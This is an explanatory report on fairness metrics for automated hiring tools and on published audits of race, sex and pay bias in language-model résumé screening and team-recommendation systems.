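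Supporters of equal selection argue that the applicant pool may reflect discrimination. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite studies in which women avoided applying for male-dominated jobs because they expected unfair treatment. Demographic parity would carry the resulting shortage of women through to the shortlist. Opponents reply that separate cut-offs for men and women treat two people with the same score differently because of their sex. Equal numbers on a shortlist also don't guarantee equal numbers of hires, because a manager still chooses among the candidates.

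### Equal opportunity and the meaning of "qualified"

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity as an alternative that compares only qualified people:

P(selected | qualified man) = P(selected | qualified woman)

The tool in the example selects all the qualified men and all the qualified women, so it meets equal opportunity. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires unqualified men and women to be selected at equal rates. The tool meets this too, because it selects no unqualified people. Selecting 50 men and 50 women would meet both equal opportunity and demographic parity, but it would fail equalised odds because it would include 20 of the 70 unqualified women and none of the 50 unqualified men.

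A perfect predictor always meets equal opportunity, so the rule never requires an employer to reject people it knows to be good. Hardt and colleagues also argue that the rule improves incentives. If a tool identifies talent well in men but poorly in women, an employer under this rule can't leave the women to suffer for the tool's errors, so it has a reason to find better information about them.

The weakness of equal opportunity as a measure is that someone has to decide who is qualified. Suppose 50 of the women in the example could do the job well, the same number as the men, but the employer relied on managers who recognised only 30 of those women as qualified. The same tool then selects 50 of 50 qualified men and 30 of 50 qualified women, which is a large violation of equal opportunity. The employer's records would still show a perfect result, because they list the other 20 women as unqualified.

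*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with arrest records. Police record more arrests in neighbourhoods that they patrol more heavily, so a person without an arrest record may have committed a crime without being caught. Equal opportunity measured against those records does not correct for the unequal policing.

Employers usually judge who is qualified by past hiring decisions or performance ratings, which may reflect managers' bias, or by a degree requirement, which may not predict good work. A vendor's claim that its tool meets equal opportunity therefore means little unless the vendor also explains who judged which applicants were qualified, and on what evidence.

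### Calibration, and why the measures conflict

Many tools produce a score, and a recruiter needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. A score is calibrated across groups if, for every value s:

P(qualified | score s, man) = P(qualified | score s, woman)

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan use a stronger version in which the score is also a correct probability. Among men who score 0.6, 60% should be qualified, and the same should be true among women. They argue that if a score lacks this property, the people using it have an incentive to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently.

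Calibration is a weak protection on its own. A tool that gave every man in the example a score of 0.5 and every woman 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, because 50% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would select all 100 men and none of the women. A score can also be calibrated to a biased label, such as managers' past hiring decisions.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration usually conflicts with equal treatment of equally qualified people. Their two conditions for equal treatment extend equalised odds from yes-or-no selections to scores: qualified men and women should receive the same average score, and so should unqualified men and women. A calibrated score can meet both conditions only if the tool predicts perfectly or the same share of each group is qualified.

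The reason takes only a little algebra. Let b be the share of a group that is qualified, x the average score of its qualified members and y that of its unqualified members. With calibrated scores, the group's average score must equal b:

bx + (1 − b)y = b

which rearranges to

y = [b / (1 − b)] × (1 − x)

For the men b is 0.5, so y = 1 − x. For the women b is 0.3, so y = 0.43 × (1 − x). If x and y are the same for both sexes, both equations can hold only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if all the conditions nearly hold, either prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' shares are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as to software.

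Chouldechova's result concerns selections rather than scores. She starts from predictive parity, which requires that the same share of the selected people in each group be qualified. Call that share v. With b again as the share of the whole group that is qualified, the selection rates are tied together by an identity:

selection rate of the unqualified = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × selection rate of the qualified

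If the share of selected applicants who are qualified (v) is the same for both groups, but the share of all applicants who are qualified (b) differs, a tool can't select qualified applicants at equal rates across the groups and also select unqualified applicants at equal rates. The exceptions are trivial or rare, such as a tool that selects nobody or one that never selects an unqualified person.

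Suppose a less accurate tool selects 40 of the 50 qualified men and 24 of the 30 qualified women, which is 80% of each. It also selects 10 unqualified men and 6 unqualified women, so 80% of the selected people of each sex are qualified. The tool meets both equal opportunity and predictive parity, but it selects 20% of unqualified men and only 8.6% of unqualified women. An unqualified man is therefore more than twice as likely to get an interview as an unqualified woman.

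Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. The developer replied that the score met predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

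The conflict is probably easier to accept in hiring than in a criminal court, where people wrongly placed above the cut-off may receive harsher treatment. In hiring they receive an interview, and the more serious error is to reject someone qualified. An employer can reject qualified men and women at the same rate and still keep predictive parity, as the less accurate tool does, if it accepts that unqualified men and women will be selected at different rates. This compromise still leaves the overall selection rates unequal. The less accurate tool selects 50 men and 30 women, so its impact ratio is again 0.6.

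### If only the applicant's group changed

All of these measures use statistics about groups. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical figures for group, qualification and selection even though the causes differ. People might reasonably consider one situation fair and the other unfair, but the measures would give the same result for both.

Kusner and colleagues therefore proposed a measure based on causes. A tool is counterfactually fair if an applicant's result would have been the same had she belonged to another group:

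P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the tool's result, A is the protected attribute, a is the applicant's actual group, a′ is another group and X is everything else on her record. To calculate this, an auditor needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each detail of a person's life affects the others. The auditor uses the applicant's record to estimate background factors that her sex did not cause. The auditor then sets her sex to male in the model, recalculates everything that sex affects, perhaps including her college and career breaks, and runs the tool on the altered record.

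Counterfactual fairness differs from a paired audit, which usually changes only the name on an application. If a woman went to a women's college, both versions of her application will list it. A tool that marks down applicants from that college can pass the audit, but it is not counterfactually fair, because she would have gone to a different college if she were a man.

Causal reasoning can also show why deleting a protected attribute sometimes makes a tool less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that considers only the car's colour will overcharge that group. Including race in the model lets the insurer correct for the group's preference for red cars and remove the overcharge.

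The safest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only information that the protected attribute did not influence. In hiring this may leave very little, because sex or race can affect schooling, work experience and hobbies. The result also depends on a causal model that nobody can fully check. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. For example, the male version of a female engineer might have her career, or the career a man with her talents would typically have had.

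*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) raises a different objection, that counterfactual fairness basically requires equal selection rates. If background factors are distributed alike among men and women, a tool whose results depend only on those factors will select both at the same rate. The tool that selects 50 men and 30 women would then fail. Supporters of counterfactual fairness may welcome this, because they think the missing 20 women lost their chance to qualify through causes outside their control. An employer may answer that it needs people who can do the job now, regardless of why others can't.

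### Scores and ranked lists

Some tools leave the cut-off to the employer, so they have no selection rate to audit. Under New York's rules, the auditor instead calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and compares those rates in an impact ratio (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*).

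The median score may be far from the employer's cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scorers are 16 men and four women. The scoring rates are equal, so the audit shows an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the women's impact ratio is 0.25.

For a ranked list, an auditor can instead measure whether the top places reflect a target share. One such measure is skew, where k is the number of places that the auditor examines and ln is the natural logarithm:

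skew at k = ln(group's share of the top k places / group's target share)

Skew is zero when the group has exactly its target share, negative when it has less, and positive when it has more. If the target is 50% women, the list above has a skew for women of ln(0.2 / 0.5), or −0.92, in the top 20 and zero in the top 100. If the target is instead 37.5%, women's share of the people judged qualified, the skew in the top 20 is −0.63.

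Skew suits how recruiters work, since they often read from the top and stop when they have enough candidates. But someone has to choose the target, and that choice raises the same disagreement between demographic parity, equal selection and equal opportunity. The measure also ignores order within the top k, so four women in places 17 to 20 count the same as four in places 1 to 4. Auditors can reduce this problem by calculating skew for several values of k.

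### Whether the score predicts good work

A tool can pass several fairness tests and still be useless for finding qualified people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, 80 of the 200 are qualified, and the employer picks 40 men and 40 women by lottery. On average, the lottery selects 40% of the qualified and 40% of the unqualified applicants of each sex, so it meets demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. But on average only 32 of the 80 people selected are qualified.

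Validity is the extent to which a tool measures what it is supposed to measure. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, argue that research on bias has neglected it, and they propose two measures for tools that compare candidates in pairs:

criterion validity = pairs in which the tool picks the better candidate / all pairs with a better candidate

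discriminant validity = pairs in which the tool declines to choose / all pairs of equally qualified candidates

Castleman and colleagues make unequal pairs of résumés by adding or removing qualifications listed in a job advertisement, so that one is clearly stronger. They make equal pairs by rewording a résumé and giving each copy different signals of race and sex. A lottery that picks at random would have a criterion validity of about 0.5 and a discriminant validity of zero, because it always chooses one, even when the résumés are equal. Many real systems also have to choose, so for those they check whether each group is chosen in about half of the equal pairs.

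These tests need no hiring records, so an outsider can run them on a new tool. However, they define a good candidate as one who matches the job advertisement. A tool could always prefer the résumé with more of the listed skills and still fail to predict who will work well, and Castleman and colleagues describe high scores on these tests as necessary but not sufficient. For stronger evidence, an employer would have to compare the tool's ratings of applicants with their later job performance, preferably after hiring some people with low ratings.

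Validity also matters in US law, because an employer can more easily defend a gap in selection rates as a result of the job's requirements if the score predicts performance well. But a test that predicts performance well for applicants as a whole may still predict it poorly for women.

### Gaps that an overall ratio can hide

An audit that checks race and sex separately can miss a disadvantage that affects only people in two groups at once. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply, and the tool selects 30 of the Black women and 50 from each of the other groups. The selection rate is 40% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, and it is also 40% for women and 50% for men. Both impact ratios are 0.8, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule on race and on sex, but Black women's impact ratio is 0.6 compared with each of the other groups. Castleman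 and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the four combinations of race and sex as separate groups, but the smaller groups make the significance test less able to detect a real gap.

Combining results from different jobs can be just as misleading. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and a tool selects 60% of men and 40% of women for the first, and 40% of men and 60% of women for the second. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.67 for each job, but 1 when the jobs are combined. Combining jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in either one. Suppose one job takes half its applicants and another takes a tenth, regardless of sex. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 80 women for the second, the overall selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women.

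US guidelines apply to each job separately. In some pymetrics positions, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact that was not visible in the pooled figures. An employer that tests hundreds of jobs separately will get some false alarms by chance, so they also used a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so any bias there would have gone undetected.

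An auditor can't calculate these ratios without knowing applicants' groups. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The results can be misleading if the people who disclose their group differ from those who don't. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. All the men report their sex, but only 50 of the women do, including 24 of those selected. The measured impact ratio is then 0.96 rather than 0.6. New York's rules require employers to publish the number of people left out because their category was unknown, according to the National Law Review, but that number doesn't show how many of them were selected.

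US employers may soon have fewer official reasons to collect such data. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which employers list their staff by race and sex. Its agenda also includes a proposal to drop the requirement to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

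## Do language models favour some candidates when they screen résumés?

Many teams have tested language models on invented applicants whose names signal race and sex. The results disagree about which groups the models favour, but most of the gaps from names alone are small. Recent models more often favour women and Black candidates than men and white candidates. However, Black men do worse in some tests, and women receive lower salary estimates in others.

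### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

One of the broadest comparisons is the paired audit by Gao and colleagues. They took 6,006 advertisements for entry-level US jobs and made four pairs of profiles for each, which gave 24,024 pairs. Each of 14 models then gave every profile a separate "yes" or "no" for a phone screen. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out, so the gap is:

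gap = (pairs in which only the white name got a yes − pairs in which only the Black name did) / all pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points ((953 − 443) / 24,024), almost exactly the gap of 2.1 points in the 2022 audit of large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing so many models.

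Gao and colleagues tested 13 of the models for sex bias, using 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Released | Profiles advanced in the race test | Names favoured, by race | Names favoured, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | White, by 2.12 points | Male, by 1.92 points |
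| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | No clear gap | Female, by 5.80 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | Black, by 0.61 points | Female, by 1.85 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | Black, by 3.01 points | Female, by 0.84 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | No clear gap | Female, by 0.53 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | Black, by 1.04 points | Female, by 2.12 points |
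| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | Black, by 1.60 points | Female, by 0.67 points |

Nearly all of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. The exception is the gender gap for Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, so the men's impact ratio was 0.79.

A model can respond to names and still show a gap near zero. Claude 3 Haiku gave the two candidates opposite answers in 2,282 pairs, nearly one in ten, but 1,099 of these favoured the white name and 1,183 the Black name. Some of this is probably random variation, because language models can answer the same request differently even at the most predictable setting, which Gao and colleagues used. In the rest, individual applicants would be gaining or losing interviews because of their names, even though the average for each group barely changes.

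The test was also much simpler than real screening. The models saw each employer's name, the job title, the location and the posting date, but not the job's requirements. The profiles listed little more than education and past jobs. The researchers switched off the reasoning that the GPT-5 models can do before they answer. Something besides the names also seems to have changed between tests, because GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, advanced 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the sex test. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

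The paper describes its results as a reversal across model generations, but only one model in the panel dates from 2023. That model also answered yes for 91% of profiles, so it did hardly any screening.

### The earlier finding for white names

The best-known study from 2024, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a strong preference for white names, but it tested embedding models, which don't write answers. A screening tool can use one to convert a job description and résumés into numbers, then rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to the job description's. The models came from Salesforce, Contextual AI and Mistral, according to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test*.

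Wilson and Caliskan tested language models on over 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of cases and female names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in 100% of cases. These percentages are shares of statistical comparisons, not of applicants, so they measure how consistent the preference was but not how many interviews anyone would lose because of it. Document length and how common a name is in ordinary text also affected which résumés the models selected, so a name could lower a résumé's rank partly because it is rare.

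The study remains relevant to employers that use embeddings to search large databases of candidates. It doesn't show how a chat model would answer a question about the same candidates, and it doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who tested no embedding models.

### Scores favour women, but not always Black men

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions, then added a name. On average, GPT-3.5 scored women 0.45 points higher than similar men, whereas it favoured men in the yes-or-no test. This result is harder to reconcile with the claimed reversal.

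Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Black women's advantage largely offset Black men's disadvantage, so an audit that looked at race alone would have found an average difference of only 0.07 points between Black and white candidates. Gao and colleagues could have missed a similar pattern because they report race gaps for men and women combined.

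Even differences of less than half a point on a 100-point scale matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. Black men's impact ratio against Black women would be about 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule.

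The team later added four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than white men, according to the researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). Some models released after 2023 therefore still penalised Black men.

The preference for women also appears outside the US. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names in turn, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs as finance managers, secretaries, doctors or nurses. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, or about one extra point in every six evaluations. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and not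 statistically clear for Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers hid the names, the gap almost disappeared.

The models also gave women higher scores for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan. A model that copied the country's employment patterns would probably have favoured men. But the résumés were American ones that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rewritten, and none of the five models was Japanese. The study therefore shows that the preference persists when the language and format change, but it does not show how models would judge real Japanese careers.

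### Higher scores can come with lower pay

Whether a model favours women or men can depend on what the employer asks it to decide. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real résumés and asked separately whether they would hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what pay to offer. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to say they would hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered women less money. With all industries combined, the pay gap was less than three cents in the dollar.

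The work began as a 2024 thesis and covers older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. It is further evidence that some models favoured women for hiring before the generation of models where Gao and colleagues found the change.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, looked at pay in more detail. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, but much more than the name changed. A female version might begin with "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" and describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager". The male version would begin with "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" and describe a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

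Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899 a year. Differences between racial groups were less consistent across models.

Part of the pay gap came from the descriptions. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues combined male names, titles and pronouns with the female descriptions, and female ones with the male descriptions. The male descriptions raised the pay estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An employer might reasonably pay a "technical lead" more than a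 "people manager", so not all of the gap is unequal treatment of identical candidates. But if men and women tend to describe the same work differently, a model that rewards the male style will still produce unequal pay.

These results are compatible with a preference for women in shortlisting. A tool could advance more women and then suggest lower salaries for them, and an audit that checked only the shortlist would miss the lower salaries.

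### Why the audits disagree

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because researchers have reached different conclusions about the same model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

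One possible reason is the form of the question. A benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers created applications by combining 12 basic profiles in each field with 40 names. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four.

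The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons by race or sex remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring test, Black and white candidates differed by 0.2 points, which chance could explain. Black candidates' average rating was 0.05 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, Black candidates' advantage in those models fell from 0.08 points to 0.01.

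This is good evidence that names alone have little effect on these models' average decisions. The evidence is weaker for borderline candidates, because 12 résumés may include few of them, and they are the most likely to gain or lose from a small preference. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used 210 résumés for 14 jobs and also found little or no bias by name in four models. It tested names associated with race and ethnicity, and Indian surnames associated with caste.

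The order of the candidates also affects the choice in side-by-side comparisons. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose women in 54.8% of comparisons with men. But it chose whoever was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time, so a woman's position mattered far more than her sex. The effect was much smaller in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, where being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place. An auditor who doesn't vary the order could easily mistake its effect for discrimination.

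*Small Changes, Big Impact (2026)*, a study from Singapore, found that 18 models agreed more closely on which groups to favour when they compared candidates directly than when they scored each one separately.

The information given alongside a résumé can also affect the result. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that adding realistic hiring context produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. This is several times the largest race gap Gao and colleagues found with their bare profiles. A model that looks neutral in a simple test may therefore need a second test with the employer's real instructions and job description.

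Researchers also signal identity in different ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". The models it tested gave advice on health, salary and the law rather than screening applicants. The advice barely differed between Black and white users when names signalled race, but it often differed when dialect or explicit labels did, sometimes in opposite directions. If hiring models behave similarly, an audit based on names could miss bias against applicants whose résumés mention a Black professional society or are written in a particular style.

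*Fairness Is Not Enough (2025)* compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models scored the named versions higher and others scored them lower. So if a model scores a résumé lower with a Black name than with no name, that doesn't by itself show racial bias, because a white name may lower the score just as much.

Location may matter within a country as well as between countries. In An and colleagues' first study, GPT-3.5 favoured women more and penalised Black men less when applicants came from California or New York than when they came from Florida, Georgia or Texas. The researchers treat this as suggestive because they had only five states to compare. A national employer would still have reason to test applications from more than one place.

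### Did later training cause the change?

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Its hypothesis is that developers may have overcorrected during post-training, the later stage in which they reward some kinds of answer over others. If they penalise answers that look prejudiced against women or minorities, the model might learn to favour those groups. Gao and colleagues and Castleman and colleagues offer similar explanations.

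Gao and colleagues compared the behaviour of different finished models, which also vary in size, training text and developer. Size alone might matter a great deal. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B four months apart, but the first favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the second showed no clear gap. A direct test of post-training's effect would give the same applications to one model before and after post-training.

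Gao and colleagues cite a correlation between the race and sex gaps as further support, since a single cause could have shifted both. The correlation is 0.31 across the 13 models with both figures. It falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, so this evidence also depends on that one model.

On present evidence, post-training is a plausible explanation for the preferences in recent models, and the Japanese study offers some indirect support. Hoffstedde and colleagues found the largest preferences for women in three commercial Western models and smaller ones in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. This might reflect differences in post-training, though they note that their design can't establish the cause. A general reversal is less certain, particularly for sex, because An and colleagues and Gerszberg and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and other early models already favoured women.

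### Do the models pick the better candidate?

Castleman and colleagues ran their validity tests on nine models, using pairs of résumés that differed by one, two or three relevant qualifications. The table shows how often five of the models picked the better candidate, and how often they correctly declined to choose between equally qualified software engineers.

| Model | Better candidate chosen, one qualification apart | Better candidate chosen, three apart | Better candidate chosen, real résumés | Declined to choose between equals |
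|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 90% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 43% | 96% |

The larger and newer models did better, and all nine date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models would probably score higher. But cheaper models are attractive to an employer with thousands of applications, and some of the cheaper models did badly. Both kinds of test are necessary because Llama 3.3 70B handled equal candidates well largely by declining to choose, which it often did even when one candidate was clearly better.

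In at least 84% of their errors, most models failed to choose a candidate rather than choosing the weaker one. Failing to choose is relatively harmless if a person then reads both résumés. When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they chose white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups. For a sales job that required German, the gaps were smaller or reversed.

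When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated weaker candidates from every group at similar rates. Race and sex therefore seem to have worked mainly as tie-breakers. That could still affect many people, because a popular job attracts many applicants with similar qualifications, and the employer has to choose among them.

These scores probably overstate how well the models would do in real hiring, because language models wrote most of the résumés. The models' success rate fell by an average of nine percentage points on anonymised real résumés from a Reddit forum. The models were slightly better at spotting differences in educational credentials than in soft skills such as curiosity.

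The form of the question affects accuracy as well as bias. Roy and colleagues compared six ways of asking about a candidate and found that numerical scores generally distinguished between levels of qualification better than pass-or-fail answers did. An employer that asks a model only for a yes or no may lose useful information.

### A preference for machine-written résumés

Many applicants now use language models to write or polish their résumés, which introduces a bias because models tend to favour their own writing. This bias is not directly related to race or sex. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models produce new versions, then had each model compare its own version with the original. The models tended to favour their own versions even after the researchers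 controlled for content quality. On the researchers' measure, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Preferences between different models' writing were less consistent. For example, DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own versions over Llama's, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference.

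The experiment compared versions of the same résumé, so it doesn't show which groups of applicants would gain from the preference for machine-written résumés. If older or poorer applicants use language models less to write theirs, the preference would put them at a disadvantage that an audit varying only applicants' names can't detect. Employers can reduce the preference by instructing the model to ignore who or what wrote the résumé, or by combining its judgement with that of smaller models that are less able to recognise their own writing. These measures cut the preference by 17% to 63% in the experiments.

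## Do team-composition tools repeat the patterns of past teams?

Team-composition tools that learn from past teams tend to repeat those teams' patterns, because developers train and test the tools on how well they reproduce them. Language models can propose a team without records of past teams, and their choices are harder to predict. They tend to give women and men with the same skills different roles, though they don't consistently pass over women when choosing members.

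### How a team recommender turns skills into names

A neural team recommender takes a list of required skills and gives every person in a database a probability of belonging on the team. Loghmani and Fani (2023), in *Bootless Application of Greedy Re-ranking Algorithms in Fair Neural Team Formation*, trained one on films from IMDb. They treated each film as a team, its cast and crew as the members, and its genres as the required skills. They removed very small teams and people with few credits, which left 32,059 films, 2,011 people and 23 genres.

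A request for a science-fiction thriller switches on two of the model's 23 inputs. The inputs feed a layer of 100 intermediate values, which produce a probability for each of 2,011 people. During training, software adjusts the model so that the people who made each film get higher probabilities and everyone else gets lower ones. The user picks the people with the highest probabilities, as many as the team needs.

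The records include only teams that existed, so they contain no evidence of how, for example, a film would have turned out with a different editor. Saeedi and Fani's *Neural Shifts in Collaborative Team Recommendation* reports that the standard datasets contain no unsuccessful teams, so researchers invent some and label them as failures.

This design favours people who already appear often in the records. Suppose the records contain 100 thrillers, and one editor worked on 20 of them while another worked on two. A model given only the genre will assign them probabilities of about 0.20 and 0.02. These figures accurately measure how often each editor got work, but that may depend on contacts or luck as well as skill. Because the tool recommends only the people with the highest probabilities, it may never recommend the second editor, much as a cut-off can enlarge a bias in hiring scores.

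Team-composition tools recommend few women when there are few women in their data. If 5% of the people in a database are women, about 60% of ten-person teams chosen at random would have no women (0.95¹⁰). If those women have also each worked on fewer teams than the men, the model will rank them lower and recommend them less often than random selection would pick them. *Understanding and Addressing Gender Bias in Expert Finding Task* (Amendola, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in tools that look for experts on question-and-answer websites, where models that relied on reputation and activity favoured men.

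### Changing the ranking or the training

Loghmani and Fani tried to correct the preference for familiar names by re-ranking, which means reordering the finished list to meet a target. They called people "popular" if they had worked on more than the average of 62.45 films, which covered 42.6% of the people in the data. The re-ranking algorithms moved less popular people up until the list had roughly the same mix as the data. The researchers measured the remaining imbalance with a divergence:

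divergence = sum over groups of [share of the list × ln(share of the list / target share)]

The logarithm is each group's skew, so the divergence is the average skew, weighted by each group's share of the list. It is zero when the list matches the target. For a list of only popular people, it is ln(1 / 0.426), or 0.85. Loghmani and Fani averaged the divergence over different list lengths, with more weight on the top places. They measured accuracy by counting the real team members in the top ten, with higher places counting more. A perfect list scores 100%.

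| Method | Divergence before | Divergence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural model | 0.232 | 0.028 | 1.06% | 0.25% |
| Neural model with a richer representation of skills | 0.278 | 0.024 | 1.27% | 0.22% |
| Random choice, without re-ranking | 0.007 | – | 0.31% | – |

The re-ranking in the table removed about nine tenths of the divergence but also more than three quarters of the accuracy. Both models ended up less accurate than random choice, which gave a balanced list without re-ranking. The re-ranking therefore seems to have removed useful information along with the preference for popular people. The models weren't very accurate before re-ranking either, which is unsurprising because they had to pick a film's crew from 2,011 people using only its genres.

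"Accuracy" here means naming the people who made the film. Recommending a cinematographer who would have done the job equally well counts as an error if someone else was hired. Popular people hold many of the jobs in the test films, so a method that recommends fewer of them will usually score lower. The experiment can't show whether the re-ranked teams would have made worse films.

Loghmani and Fani examined popularity but not gender. Ghasr Loghmani's later master's thesis, *Adila* (2024), examined both on two large datasets and found that the models strongly favoured popular people and men. The thesis also tested a probabilistic form of re-ranking, which makes changes only where a group's share is lower than a fair lottery would plausibly produce. This substantially reduced bias without reducing accuracy, but re-ranking alone was not enough when the training data were 95% men and 5% women.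 The software that accompanies this research, Fani-Lab's *Adila*, includes results for films and computer science papers.

The choice of target is also a problem with such data. If the target is women's share of past team members, a perfectly corrected tool will recommend one woman for every 20 places. That may be fair to the people in the database by the standard of demographic parity, but it repeats the make-up of past teams. An organisation that wants a different make-up has to choose another target, such as women's share of the people with the required skills, or add more women to the database.

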